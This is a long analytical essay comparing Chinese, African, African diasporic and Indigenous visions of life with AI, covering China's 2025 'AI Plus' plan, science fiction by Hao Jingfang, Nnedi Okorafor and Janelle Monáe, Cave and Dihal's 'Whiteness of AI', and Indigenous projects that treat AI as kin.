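In August 2025, China's government published its own vision of life with AI, the "AI Plus" plan (State Council, 2025). The plan covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but does not define whether penetration refers to people, households or firms. By 2035, under the plan, China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post pointed out that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI.

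The State Council devotes a section to consumer abundance, and parts of it resemble a Californian company's product launch. The council wants more AI phones, home robots, wearable devices and intelligent cars, and more "personalized" and "emotional" consumption.

The State Council treats jobs differently from most of the American authors. It assumes that people will keep working and makes the government responsible for ensuring they can. Officials are to assess the risk to employment, retrain workers and steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs. AI agents should be used first for dangerous work and for jobs that employers can't fill. The plan includes no basic income and doesn't describe what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

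The State Council's plan also gives care more attention than Amodei's or Altman's essays do. It covers elder care, childcare and help for disabled people, and calls for a "warmer smart society". But AI is to provide much of that warmth, including "emotional comfort and companionship". An interdependent view of people would lead a planner to ask who should keep an old person company, but the State Council mainly considers which technology could do it.

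The plan promises government services that anticipate citizens' needs. It also calls for more AI in policing, early warnings of threats to public order and "precise identification of information" online. It has much to say about what officials should learn about citizens, but it does not discuss how citizens might remove them from office. Rule by the Communist Party is the plan's clearest cultural default, though someone writing for China's provinces and ministries could hardly question it.

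The State Council's plan presents poor countries as partners that China will help to build their own AI. It calls AI an "international public good", favours open-source models and supports making the United Nations the main channel for global rules. This gives the Global South a larger role than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where it receives foreign aid. The approach also suits China, which wants foreign customers and allies, and the plan names no African or Latin American government as a co-author.

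Jasanoff and Kim's term "sociotechnical imaginary" fits AI Plus better than any executive's essay, because a government has begun to carry out the vision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a follow-up *"AI + Education" Action Plan* and the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, under which officials will select 1,000 benchmark companies.

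### Chinese proposals for living with AI

Some Chinese thinkers ask what kind of relationship people should have with intelligent machines. In *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), Chinese philosophers discuss AI using Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas. Its editor, Song Bing of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a centre in Beijing, has argued that these traditions see humans as part of nature rather than above it, and that the *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal. If so, people who know these traditions may find a new kind of intelligent being less alarming.

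Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants humans and AI to live in symbiosis. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed "super co-alignment", in which people keep some outside control over AI, but AI also develops self-awareness and empathy, and humans and machines adjust their values to each other over time. Most alignment research instead looks for ways to make machines follow human values.

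Disagreements between people and the AI are the hard case. If people can always overrule the AI, it does most of the adjusting, and if they can't, they depend on its empathy, much as the Culture's citizens depend on the good character of their Minds. Banks gave conscious machines a vote, which also weakens the idea that only Chinese philosophy leads to this view. Chinese philosophers disagree among themselves, too. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has warned against giving machines the ability to reflect on and rewrite their own rules.

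The AI Plus plan also uses the word "symbiosis" in a heading about social governance. The text under it covers smart city infrastructure, AI in rural areas and automated paperwork, but not what people and machines might owe each other.

### A collectivist China and an individualist West

The usual contrast has some support, but the five visions don't all fit it. Stacy cites the literary scholar Mengtian Sun, who observes that the American Dream emphasises individual aspiration, while the Chinese Dream, President Xi Jinping's slogan, centres on the nation and its rejuvenation. The AI Plus plan likewise presents AI as a means to "Chinese-style modernization".

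| Question | *Folding Beijing* | *Vagabonds* (Mars) | *The Wages of Humanity* (the lost planet) | *AI 2041*, closing story | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts? | The city's growth; for Lao Dao, a child | The community, whose members want to find themselves | One owner | Citizens, who need respect as well as goods | The nation and its consumers |
| How do people get what they need? | Wages for unnecessary work | Basic income, workshops and a shared archive | They buy it, including air | A state card and rewards for kindness | Jobs, markets and public services |
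| Who governs? | Officials | A consul | The owner, through robots | An elected government | The state under the Party |
| Who is missing or only receives help? | Third Space's waste workers | Nobody only receives help; the planets are rivals | Everyone else | People outside Australia | Citizens as voters |

Individuals matter a great deal in these stories. In *Folding Beijing*, Lao Dao acts alone and for money, and nobody in Third Space organises a protest or a union. The collectivist argument that some people must live less so that everyone can have work comes from the comfortable side of the city, and Lao Dao senses something "cold and cruel" in it. Hao's interview with RADII is titled *I Believe in the Individual*.

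*Vagabonds* has a collectivist planet and an individualist one, but Conn (2020) gives a reason for caution about treating it as better evidence for the contrast. In *Making a Mess of the World*, she reads Mars as China seen through Western stereotypes, and Earth as the West seen through Chinese ones. On this reading, Hao's collectivist planet partly depicts what foreigners believe about China. The novel also shows how such beliefs can be mistaken. Eko finds that the walls of his room on Mars are transparent and concludes that Martians have no privacy. He later learns that he can make the walls opaque, and that Martians build with glass because of the materials they have.

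Ken Liu, the American novelist who translated both *Folding Beijing* and *Vagabonds*, objects to generalizing about Chinese science fiction. Anglophone readers often ask him how it differs from science fiction in English, a question he calls ill-defined in *Introduction: China Dreams*, which opens his 2016 anthology *Invisible Planets*. He writes that a hundred American writers would give a hundred descriptions of American science fiction, and that the same is true in China. He also asks readers not to treat every story as a coded attack on the Chinese government, because its author may be writing about all of humanity. He has said that "nothing matches" if a reader tries to match the planets in *Vagabonds* to China and America in any detail.

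Liu's warning leaves room for some links between a story and its country. Schneider-Vielsäcker (2020) shows in *Images of Alternative Chinese Futures* that Chinese authors, including Chen Qiufan, comment critically on official visions such as the Chinese Dream. Liu told an interviewer in Pocketmags' *Chinese sci-fi travels well. Here's why* that science fiction is most interesting for "what it says about the society that produces it". For example, a reader can learn something about employment policy in Beijing from Hao's rubbish sorters without learning what Chinese people are like. A survey of Chinese and American respondents would be better evidence of that than a novel.

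Critics can also exaggerate how foreign the fiction is. Di Filippo writes that no American or British author now working would have conceived *Vagabonds* as Hao did. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Vagabonds by Hao Jingfang* (2020), from the same magazine, compares the novel's planets, with reservations, to Anarres and Urras, the anarchist and capitalist worlds of Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974). Boing Boing's *Folding Beijing* (2016) points to earlier Western novels whose characters take turns being awake, including Philip José Farmer's *Dayworld*. Hao told Uncanny Magazine that reading translated fiction led her to write science fiction. Liu Cixin's debt to Clarke is so well known that Rothman (2015) titled a profile of him *China's Arthur C. Clarke*.

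### What censors and translators let through

Chinese authors can't publish everything they might want to say about who governs. Science fiction suffered from the suppression of free expression after the 1989 killings near Tiananmen Square, according to ChinaFile's *The Fantastic Truth About China*. It revived in the 1990s, and newer writers ask whether China's development has been fair. *Folding Beijing* shows how much an author can say about inequality, since Hao names the capital and makes its officials responsible for the system.

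The absence of any revolt is harder to interpret. Hao explains that political rebellion is a cliché in science fiction and that most people care about their families and their work, whatever the structure above them. This is a good literary reason, but an author who feared the censor would also leave out the revolt, so readers can infer little from its absence about whether Chinese writers think people should rebel. Liu Cixin is guarded too. *Liu Cixin's War of the Worlds* (2019), in The New Yorker, reports that on a trip to Washington he dismissed the idea that fiction could comment on current affairs and said the point was to escape the real world. The reporter thought growing tension between China and the United States had made him wary.

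Translation filters the evidence further. Ken Liu writes that he favoured award-winning stories that foreigners could follow without much knowledge of Chinese history, and that most of his authors had graduated from elite universities. He left out popular web fiction. His first published translation, of Chen Qiufan's "The Fish of Lijiang", became the basis of a partnership between the American magazine *Clarkesworld* and Storycom, a Chinese agency that sells stories. Vector's *Accelerated History* (2021) calls the story a smart choice of "ambassador story", partly because its sardonic picture of class and labour felt familiar to readers of recent English-language novels.

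Foreign readers may therefore see more Chinese stories about inequality than Chinese readers do, and fewer that foreign readers would find puzzling. Expecting foreign readers can also affect what authors write. Conn finds that *Vagabonds* was written with an unusual awareness of its audience abroad. According to the introduction to *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, a special issue of the *SFRA Review*, some Chinese authors still say their work has a mission to educate the West.

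### Differences that remain

The clearest remaining difference concerns work. Hao's city leader, Bob Chen's parody and the AI Plus plan all treat jobs as a reason to steer or hold back technology. Genre and audience can't easily explain this shared concern, since one source is a critic's story, one a joke and one a government order. In the American texts, new jobs appear without much help (Altman and Andreessen) or the state pays people who have lost theirs (Amodei and *AI 2027*).

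Recent history explains this better than an ancient preference for the group. *Liu Cixin's War of the Worlds* notes that tens of millions of Chinese workers lost their jobs in the 1990s, with no social security system to support them. For many, the work unit had been as much a part of their identity as their family. That experience gives the government good reason to fear mass unemployment. The same article suggests that China's rapid transformation encouraged fiction about the fate of whole societies, with individuals as cogs in larger systems.

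Banks and the libertarians both rely on the freedom to leave, but it helps the characters less in the Chinese fiction. Lao Dao would go to prison for visiting another part of his own city, Luoying feels like a stranger when she comes home from Earth, and Liu's poor can leave their planet only because its owner expels them. Three works are a small sample, though, and the American writer Le Guin also wrote about a traveller who belongs on neither of two worlds.

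Family duty is a less clear difference between the Chinese and American writing. It drives the plot of *Folding Beijing*, where Lao Ge can't visit his parents in Third Space without special permission and asks Lao Dao to take them medicine. The American essays contain nothing like this, but it would be fairer to compare the story with American novels, many of which are about parents and children.

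## Afrofuturism and Africanfuturism

Black writers disagree about whether to call their work Afrofuturism or Africanfuturism, much as Ken Liu objects to treating Chinese science fiction as one thing. The American critic Mark Dery introduced the older label, Afrofuturism, in "Black to the Future", a 1993 essay that includes interviews with the novelist Samuel R. Delany, the critic Greg Tate and the scholar Tricia Rose. Dery was puzzled that so few African Americans wrote science fiction, since they were "in a very real sense, the descendants of alien abductees", a line quoted in The Cultural Gutter's *Afrofuturism* (2008). He used the word for speculative fiction about African American concerns in a technological age, and for other African American art that borrows images of technology. How We Get To Next's *There Are Black People in the Future* notes that Tate and the critic Mark Sinker had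 already written about science fiction and Black music.

Dery also asked whether a community could imagine possible futures after others had "deliberately rubbed out" its past. Delany told him that African Americans had few images of the future because "we were systematically forbidden any images of our past". The poet and critic Hope Wabuke (2020) objects to the question itself. In *Afrofuturism, Africanfuturism, and the Language of Black Speculative Literature*, she argues that Dery starts Black history in 1619, when the first enslaved Africans reached English Virginia, and so overlooks Africa's own past and its novelists. One of her examples is *The Rape of Shavi* (1983) by the Nigerian writer Buchi Emecheta, in which Europeans fleeing nuclear war stumble on a free African kingdom and ruin it.

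In 2018 the South African writer Mohale Mashigo wrote that Africans living in Africa needed "something entirely different from Afrofuturism", and invited someone else to name it. Nnedi Okorafor, a novelist who grew up near Chicago with Nigerian parents, defined "Africanfuturism" on her blog in 2019. Brittle Paper's *Africanfuturism* (2020), the introduction to an anthology of eight stories, quotes both writers. Okorafor's term covers science fiction "rooted first and foremost in Africa" that does not put the West at its centre. It is written mostly by people of African descent and "skews optimistic". Because optimism is part of the definition, counting hopeful stories under this label would reveal little about how hopeful African writers are.

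Both labels group together very different artists. People apply "Afrofuturism" retroactively to artists as different as the rapper Missy Elliott and the novelist Toni Morrison (Actipedia). In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Africanfuturism* (2021), Wolfe finds both terms useful but thinks "futurism" describes only a small part of what the genre does. "African" is hardly more precise, since the continent has more than fifty countries. Wabuke suggests "Black Speculative Literature" as a name for all of this work, though it groups even more writers together.

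Okorafor is also hard to fit into the view that where authors live explains the futures they imagine. She was raised in Illinois and writes in English for American publishers. If her futures differ from Amodei's or Altman's, nationality and language can't be the reason, though her family's history might be.

### A house that takes sides

Okorafor's story "Mother of Invention" (2018) first appeared in the American online magazine *Slate*. It takes place in New Delta, a future Nigerian city where genetically modified grass releases clouds of pollen that can kill allergic people. Anwuli is allergic and about to give birth. Her friends and relatives shun her because the baby's father, Bayo, turned out to be married. She lives in a house he designed, controlled by an AI called Obi 3. When she goes into labour during a pollen storm, her parents don't answer the phone. But Obi 3 has secretly fitted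 the house with air filters and mechanical supports, and it lifts the house above the storm and carries her to safety.

Väätänen's "Afro- versus Africanfuturism in Nnedi Okorafor's 'The Magical Negro' and 'Mother of Invention'" (2019) points out that the Nigerians in "Mother of Invention" are in charge of both their inventions and their mistakes. The country they work with on the grass is China. Bayo named the house after *obi*, the Igbo word for home, and the name's similarity to that of a *Star Wars* character is a coincidence. Väätänen also notes that the houses are loyal to the women who live in them, even though a man built and owns them.

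The story doesn't fit a simple contrast between communal Africa and individualist California. Schmer-Galunder offers Ubuntu, an African philosophy that bases rights and responsibilities on people's dependence on one another, as an alternative to the independent self. Anwuli depends on others, but her community uses that dependence to punish her. Her family refuses to help her, and a machine helps her instead.

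Obi 3 is the kind of personal AI that Altman and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have. Okorafor's ending shows a problem with this kind of AI. Bayo's wife also has an AI house, which has absorbed her jealousy and sets off after Anwuli and the baby.

The Black American writer Andrea Hairston portrays the smart home much less favourably in *Upgrade Your ‘Dumb House,’ Today*, in which Cinnamon Jones keeps turning away people who want her to modernise her farmhouse. The radio programme Science Friday discussed the story as being about trading privacy for convenience. Unlike the refusers Amodei worries about, Cinnamon has thought her decision through, and she expects that a smart house would make her lose her mind.

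### *Death of the Author*

In Okorafor's 2025 novel *Death of the Author*, Zelu, a disabled Nigerian-American writer in Chicago, loses her teaching job and writes a novel, *Rusted Robots*, which becomes a bestseller. Chapters of *Rusted Robots* alternate with Zelu's own story and make up more than a fifth of the book, according to Wolfe's *Death of the Author by Nnedi Okorafor* (2025).

*Rusted Robots* takes place in an overgrown Nigeria that machines have inherited after an unnamed disaster wiped out nearly all of humanity. Robots called Humes have emotions and collect human stories, but believe no machine can write one. According to SciFi Mind's *Death of the Author by Nnedi Okorafor*, the NoBodies, AIs without bodies of their own, regard stories as "chaff" and want to destroy both the stories and the Humes. Hendel (2025), in *Death of the Author by Nnedi Okorafor (Review)*, describes a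 threat to both sides from space probes that have seen the inside of the sun and been driven mad by its beauty. The probes are coming to bring the sun's light to Earth, which would burn everything alive.

A Hume scholar named Ankara tries to warn the others, but NoBodies tear Ankara apart. Ngozi, apparently the last human, saves the robot. Then a NoBody called Ijele enters Ankara's body, and the two enemies become friends, although either side would kill them for it.

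Only one person is left in the world of *Rusted Robots*, so the question of how people get what they need hardly arises. The machines argue about what they owe the dead. In WPR's *‘Africanfuturism’ and dreaming of bigger, bolder African futures*, Okorafor says she doesn't see ancestors as beings of the past, and that they are "very much part of the future". In *Rusted Robots*, humans are the ancestors. The last chapter reveals that Ankara, a machine, wrote the story of Zelu, making something new out of a human family's memories. Saleh (2025) quotes Ankara's conclusion that author, art and audience form "a tissue, a web, a network". Moravec also expected machines to be humanity's heirs, but he wanted people to survive by moving their minds into them, whereas Zelu survives only because others tell her story.

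*Death of the Author* also satirizes cultural defaults. A film studio moves *Rusted Robots* to the United States and renames Ankara and Ijele "Yankee" and "Dot". Many fans prefer the film, and Zelu finds that a sequel would have to counter readers' assumption that her robots are American. The Republic's *Black Scholarship in Africanfuturism* interprets this as showing how American power holds back African thought. The review also faults Okorafor for being too uncritical of the white institutions that help Zelu. An American engineer gives her robotic legs, and a billionaire helps her reach space.

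That criticism is fair, since the present-day half of the novel relies on rich benefactors as much as any Californian essay does. Okorafor is more suspicious of companies in her earlier novel *Noor*, in which, as Pritchard recounts in *Slow Digest*, a Nigerian woman with cybernetic limbs tries to bring down a corrupt technology conglomerate. Okorafor isn't hostile to the technology itself. *The Future of Storytelling in the Age of AI*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, reports that she keeps several robots at home and is interested in how they can help disabled people.

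### *The Memory Librarian*

The American singer Janelle Monáe wrote *The Memory Librarian* (2022) with several co-authors, building on her 2018 album *Dirty Computer*. In the book, a regime called New Dawn monitors people's memories. It calls those who don't conform, many of them Black or queer, "dirty computers" and cleans them by erasing their memories. In the title story, written with Alaya Dawn Johnson, a Black woman named Seshet, who oversees the collection of memories in the city of Little Delta, falls in love with a woman who has good reason to fear the regime.

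In "Timebox", written with Eve L. Ewing, a couple move into an apartment and discover a room where they can spend hours while no time passes outside. They quarrel over whether to keep it for themselves or share it with other people who need time. Unlike the government in *Folding Beijing*, which takes waking hours away from the poor, the couple has extra hours to give.

Schmer-Galunder names Monáe, the musician Sun Ra and the novelist Octavia Butler among artists who reimagine technology as a source of liberation. In "Timebox Altar(ed)", which Monáe wrote with Sheree Renée Thomas, children build a structure out of scrap and glimpse better futures through it. Schmer-Galunder's description suits this story but not the title story, where technology mainly serves the police.

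### Wakanda as a test case

Wakanda, the kingdom in the *Black Panther* films, is the best-known high-technology African society in fiction. Two white Americans, Stan Lee and Jack Kirby, invented it for a Marvel comic in 1966. Marvel Studios, which Disney owns, made the films with an African American director, Ryan Coogler. Wakanda's wealth comes from vibranium, a rare metal that it mines and long hid from the world. Its throne is hereditary, although a challenger can win it in single combat.

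Okorafor has written Marvel comics about Wakanda, but she told WPR that her objections go down to its "very bones". She objects that Wakanda, the richest country on Earth, did nothing about slavery or colonialism, never helped its neighbours and still has a king. In the same interview, the Nigerian literary scholar Ainehi Edoro objected to Wakanda's reliance on mining and weapons, and said "it's the West that you're seeing, but acted out by Black bodies". She didn't blame the film for this, because she doesn't think it set out to represent how Africans imagine the future.

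Okorafor uses the end of the first Black Panther film to explain the difference between Afrofuturism and Africanfuturism. The king opens Wakanda's first outpost in Oakland, California, but in an Africanfuturist version he would have opened it in a neighbouring African country. Wabuke compares the Oakland project to the philanthropy of American billionaires. The film therefore kept American defaults about where help should go and who should decide on it, despite its African setting and mostly Black cast.

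Wakanda's monarchy is harder to call a default, because kings exist in Africa as well as in American fantasy, and the first film shows the danger of having one. Its villain, Killmonger, wins the throne under Wakanda's rules and orders weapons shipped around the world. In later comics by the African American writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, an uprising leads Wakanda to adopt a constitution. Neither the film nor the comics present royal rule as natural, but the films still leave the country with a monarch.

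### Who people picture as intelligent

Machines in American films usually look or sound White. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) cite experiments in which people saw race in robots, then ask why the machines are so often White. In one experiment, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of Nao, a humanoid robot, to match the skin of White and Black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the matching race, while 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". In another, researchers analysed online comments on videos of three lifelike female robots and found that the Black and East Asian robots each drew more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one.

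Cave and Dihal then look at robots, voices, stock images and films:

- Common research robots such as Nao and Pepper are made of white plastic, and the celebrity robot Sophia has a White woman's face.
- The chatbot ELIZA (1966) wrote standard middle-class English. When an Apple employee working on the voice assistant Siri asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market".
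- A Google image search for "artificial intelligence" returned some pictures too abstract to suggest a race, but the human hands and humanoid robots among the top results were all white.
- White actors played the Terminator, RoboCop and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and voiced the computers in *2001* and *Her*.

The film evidence is strong for Hollywood, though Cave and Dihal picked their examples instead of counting cases in a sample. The evidence on robots is weaker, because white plastic doesn't always represent White skin, and one of the papers Cave and Dihal quote describes most lifelike robots as "Asian or Caucasian".

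The simplest explanation for why intelligent machines are portrayed as White is that White designers make them in their own image without noticing. Cave and Dihal consider this insufficient, because White authors often gave aliens the features of other races, as with Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking villain of *Flash Gordon*. They argue that Western culture has long credited White people with intelligence, professional skill and power, so White audiences imagine a machine with all three, which might even replace them, as White. They extend the argument to general intelligence, because racist thought treated White people's reasoning as universal and everyone else's as limited by body and culture.

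Cave and Dihal's last suggestion is more speculative. Working-class women of colour do much of the cleaning and caring that gives richer people their leisure. If AI did this work, a "White utopia" could leave these women out altogether. Readers can apply this idea to essays that never describe what AI looks like by asking what happens to cleaners and carers in them. But an author may simply forget these workers without wishing to exclude them, so an omission can't establish the motive that Cave and Dihal propose.

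Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) replied that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic", not white oppression. This mostly misses the point, because Cave and Dihal were writing about how people imagine and portray AI. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, shares their concern but asks them to consider gender and the many forms whiteness takes in these machines.

Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, answered that variety is a White privilege. White characters and White-looking machines can play almost any part, while a character of colour has to represent a whole group and gets a few stereotyped roles. *Ex Machina* fits this answer fairly well. Its White android, Ava, plots her escape, while Kyoko, who looks Japanese, is a silent servant for most of the film. However, the answer also makes the theory harder to disprove, since White machines now support it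 whether they are alike or different.

### Design workshops

Researchers have also asked Black Americans who aren't professional authors to imagine future technology. They use speculative design, in which people invent objects or services from a possible future to discuss what they want. In *Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults* (2021), Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt describe online workshops in which participants were co-designers. A year later, Harrington, Shamika Klassen and Yolanda Rankin argued in *"All that You Touch, You Change"* that speculative design should expand its canon to include "Black futuring". They took their title from Butler's *Parable of the Sower*, a novel about a young Black woman who founds a religion as California collapses.

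Harrington and Dillahunt's case study had no comparison group of other young people doing the same exercise, so their workshops can't separate the effect of being Black from the effects of age, place or the instructions. Giving Black and White Americans the same survey would be better suited to that. Both papers also came out before ChatGPT and are about technology in general, so they are indirect evidence about life after AGI.

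### Debts to the past and life after AGI

| Question | "Mother of Invention" | *Rusted Robots* | *The Memory Librarian* | Wakanda on film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts? | A mother and her baby | Machines and the living Earth | Conformists, until others resist | Wakandans, later Black Americans too |
| How do people get what they need? | From a house that an ex-fiancé owns | Hardly arises | Ordinary jobs and some sharing | A rare metal under royal control |
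| Who governs? | The AI, inside the home | Nobody; machine factions fight | New Dawn | A monarch |
| Who is missing or only receives help? | The West | Humans, except Ngozi | People in other countries | Wakanda's African neighbours |

The past matters more in these works than in the essays and forecasts from California. Amodei and *AI 2027* mostly start from today's rich and poor countries and consider how much help the poor will get. In *Black Panther*, Killmonger asks why Wakanda did nothing while others enslaved and colonised Black people. If he is right, what Wakanda sends abroad is payment of a debt, and the people who receive it are entitled to complain that it is too little, as they would not be if it were aid. The film gives this argument to a murderer, but the king partly accepts it when he opens the centre in Oakland.

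Repair gets less attention than injustice in these works. Ngozi mends a robot, and Zelu thinks of rust as a sign of wisdom and of accepting one's scars. But none of them shows a society returning land or paying compensation. The Oakland centre is a gift, and the king decides its size.

Only *Rusted Robots* clearly takes place after AGI, and it has almost no people whose lives could change. Obi 3 may qualify as AGI, since it plans months ahead and understands what Anwuli wants, yet Anwuli still shops at a supermarket where nobody will look at her. New Dawn relies more on surveillance than on thinking machines. Wakanda has an AI assistant called Griot, after West Africa's oral historians, but a human scientist, the king's sister Shuri, does most of the inventing. Amodei gives more detail than any of these stories about what people would live on once machines could do nearly all intellectual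 work, though his list of options is tentative.

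## Visioning projects in the Global South and Indigenous communities

Okorafor and Monáe chose their own subjects, while in a visioning project an organiser brings people together, asks them about the future and publishes what they produce. The organiser's question, choice of participants and funder can shape the results as much as the participants' culture does. Institutions in rich countries pay for many of these projects, including ones that set out to challenge Western ideas about AI.

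### Who invited whom

The best-documented project held two workshops in Honolulu in 2019. Its organisers included Jason Edward Lewis, a Montreal professor with Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan ancestry; Angie Abdilla, who runs an Indigenous consultancy; and the Hawaiian researcher ʻŌiwi Parker Jones. Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first workshop. They were engineers, artists, linguists and other specialists, most of them from Hawaiian, Māori, Aboriginal Australian, Cree, Lakota and other Indigenous communities. Thirteen took part in the second workshop, an eight-day writing residency.

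The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) is a collection of guidelines, essays, stories and poems. It came out of discussions in which the organisers asked what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI. In one exercise, participants pictured their community 50 to 100 years in the future, gathered around an object or being that connected it to AI, and described what that object was made of. The paper also describes a prototype app that recognises everyday objects and names them in Hawaiian.

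Most of the money came from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. The Canadian research council SSHRC and Abdilla's consultancy, Old Ways, New, also contributed. Davidson (2020), writing for CIFAR, calls the paper a starting place for designing ethical AI. Northern money had limited influence on the content, because the organisers kept an Indigenous majority at the workshops and participants agreed to review the text before publication, partly to keep private knowledge out of it. But CIFAR had asked for workshops on AI and society, and the organisers chose people with a professional interest in digital technology. Such a group probably includes a smaller share of people who want nothing to do with AI than their communities do.

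The successor project, Abundant Intelligences, is much larger. It runs from March 2023 to February 2029 and has 48 researchers and collaborators in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. Lewis directs it with the Māori language specialist Hēmi Whaanga. The main grant, from Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund, is worth 23 million Canadian dollars, according to the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge*. Local groups called "pods" work with nearby communities. The pod in Hawaiʻi, for example, is designing tools that combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of the land. Work on imagined futures is concentrated between March 2025 and February 2027, so much of it is still under way.

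The funder's influence is easier to see in this project. The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, reports in *Making space for Indigenous AI* that the programme's main paper sets out work done for the grant application. In that paper, *Abundant intelligences* (2024), Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez promise to help Indigenous communities and to solve problems that interest mainstream AI researchers. A science fund would welcome the second promise, though the three may well believe in it too.

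Most participants in the two projects come from Indigenous communities in rich countries, and one contributor to the position paper is Basque, so neither project mainly represents the Global South. These communities have often had little say over technology, but their situation differs from that of the Zambian or Indonesian government.

Two other projects cover Asia. Digital Futures Lab led a network that studied AI and climate change in nine countries, including India, China and Indonesia. The network built speculative scenarios about farming, energy and disasters, consulted policy experts and wrote recommendations. It also asked how development organisations could support responsible use of AI, which assumes that they should have a role. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published a series of short scenarios, including one about a training centre in a new Asian capital.

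### AI as a relative

The Honolulu workshops grew partly out of *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), an essay which proposed that people bring AI into their "circle of relationships". Kin in this sense are beings with which people have mutual obligations, and they can include animals, plants, rocks and winds. The essay objects to AI guidelines that aim only at human well-being.

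Three contributors to the essay each draw on their own tradition, and they disagree about what would make AI a relative. The historian Noelani Arista starts from the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body grew into the first taro plant. His younger brother, also called Hāloa, tended the plant, and it fed the generations that followed. Arista respells *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, as "ʻĀIna" to suggest that people should treat AI like the land that feeds them. For Arista, a good relationship is *pono*, or in right balance. A system that enriches its developers while harming other people or the land is not *pono*, however useful it is.

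Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, writes about a future with conscious machines. The Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, but the categories are flexible, and some toys count as animate only while a child is playing with them. Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of the language, whether Cree people would accept AI as kin. Goulet first explained that they would address a younger AI as *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. He would accept AI as kin himself "with a proviso", noting that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

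The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite doesn't use intelligence as the test. In Lakota thought, humans can't create spirits, which come from elsewhere, and stones are ancestors that know things and want to help. Computers contain materials mined from the earth, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with those mines.

AGI's arrival would therefore matter a great deal to Pechawis and very little to Kite. Kite also goes further than Banks, whose Culture gives votes only to conscious machines.

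All three versions are based on an interdependent view of the self. Lewis and colleagues list assumptions they find built into computing, including that the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first. This is the independent view of the self, and it fits the personal assistants in *AI 2027* and in Altman's plans well.

### Governance and ownership

Treating AI as kin would give each community the power to make its own rules for AI. Under the position paper's guidelines, a community would base these rules on its protocols, the customs that govern how people behave towards one another and other beings. The rules would cover "the use, role and rights of AI entities in society". An AI system built with or for a community would be accountable to that community first.

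Ownership would also change, with communities deciding who may collect their data, when to share it and who benefits. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group also wants a "fundamental review" of the concepts of ownership and property, which it describes as products of non-Indigenous law. Under these guidelines, a community could hold an AI jointly, refuse it or have duties towards it, whereas Altman and Pachocki's plan gives an AI to each person on Earth.

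Some of these demands don't depend on kinship. The University of Waikato's reading list *Indigenous AI* includes a statement by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance that calls for Indigenous leadership, transparency and impact assessments. A government could adopt all three while treating AI as an ordinary tool.

Kite's chapter in the position paper, written with relatives and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan, applies kinship to hardware by comparing, step by step, building a computer with building a Lakota sweat lodge. The builders first study with knowledge keepers who understand computing, ethics and mining. They then ask why anyone needs the machine and identify everyone it will affect, including the minerals themselves and the people who live near the mines. They give something back for whatever they take, starting with fair wages and repair of the land. When the computer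 is finished, they name it and introduce it to the community. They also plan for the end of its life. Kite wants builders to look seven generations ahead when making these decisions, and admits that some steps are impossible today or would require radical changes at technology companies. This focus on what builders owe to the places their materials come from differs from Amodei's "entente", which treats chips as a supply that democracies must secure.

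A single model can run as millions of copies, and the essay also doesn't settle whether the relative is the model, each copy or the machine it runs on. A company that owns the model can alter the community's relative or switch it off. Obligations between kin are mutual, but an AI can't keep a promise that its owner overrides. The essay leaves open who pays when the relative causes harm.

The strongest doubts in the essay come from other Indigenous people. Pechawis raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner with mostly Native friends from several nations, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that companies had already advanced AI as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis expects many Cree people would refuse to accept AI as kin. Notes from the Honolulu workshop also record a worry that elders might end up talking only to machines. China's AI Plus plan offers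 something close to this as companionship.

Given this opposition, it is a mistake to call the idea of AI as kin "the Indigenous view". Both the essay and the position paper explicitly reject that label, and Lewis and colleagues add that they don't know whether frameworks rooted in particular places can become general guidelines.

### A restored kingdom and a training centre

The position paper's most detailed future is "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", a comic story by the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf in which Hawaiʻi has regained its independence as a "Queendom". An American who once served there in the army returns on holiday and has to wear a headset with an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. He pays a fee for every five seconds of English he speaks in public outside a few "free speech zones". Kuanoʻo checks his driving record and credit history. When he calls her a con woman, his friendliness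 score falls to 3.32, and the government will deport him if it drops below 3.3. She also interrupts the official history lesson to point out that the United States stole the land.

The story reverses the usual roles, since the American has to follow rules that other people made. However, the government enforces those rules with surveillance, scores and fines, methods that critics of both Silicon Valley and the Chinese government usually oppose. Running Wolf's Hawaiʻi protects a language and a people but restricts individual freedom. Most people who live in Hawaiʻi today are not Native Hawaiian, and the story doesn't mention what has happened to them.

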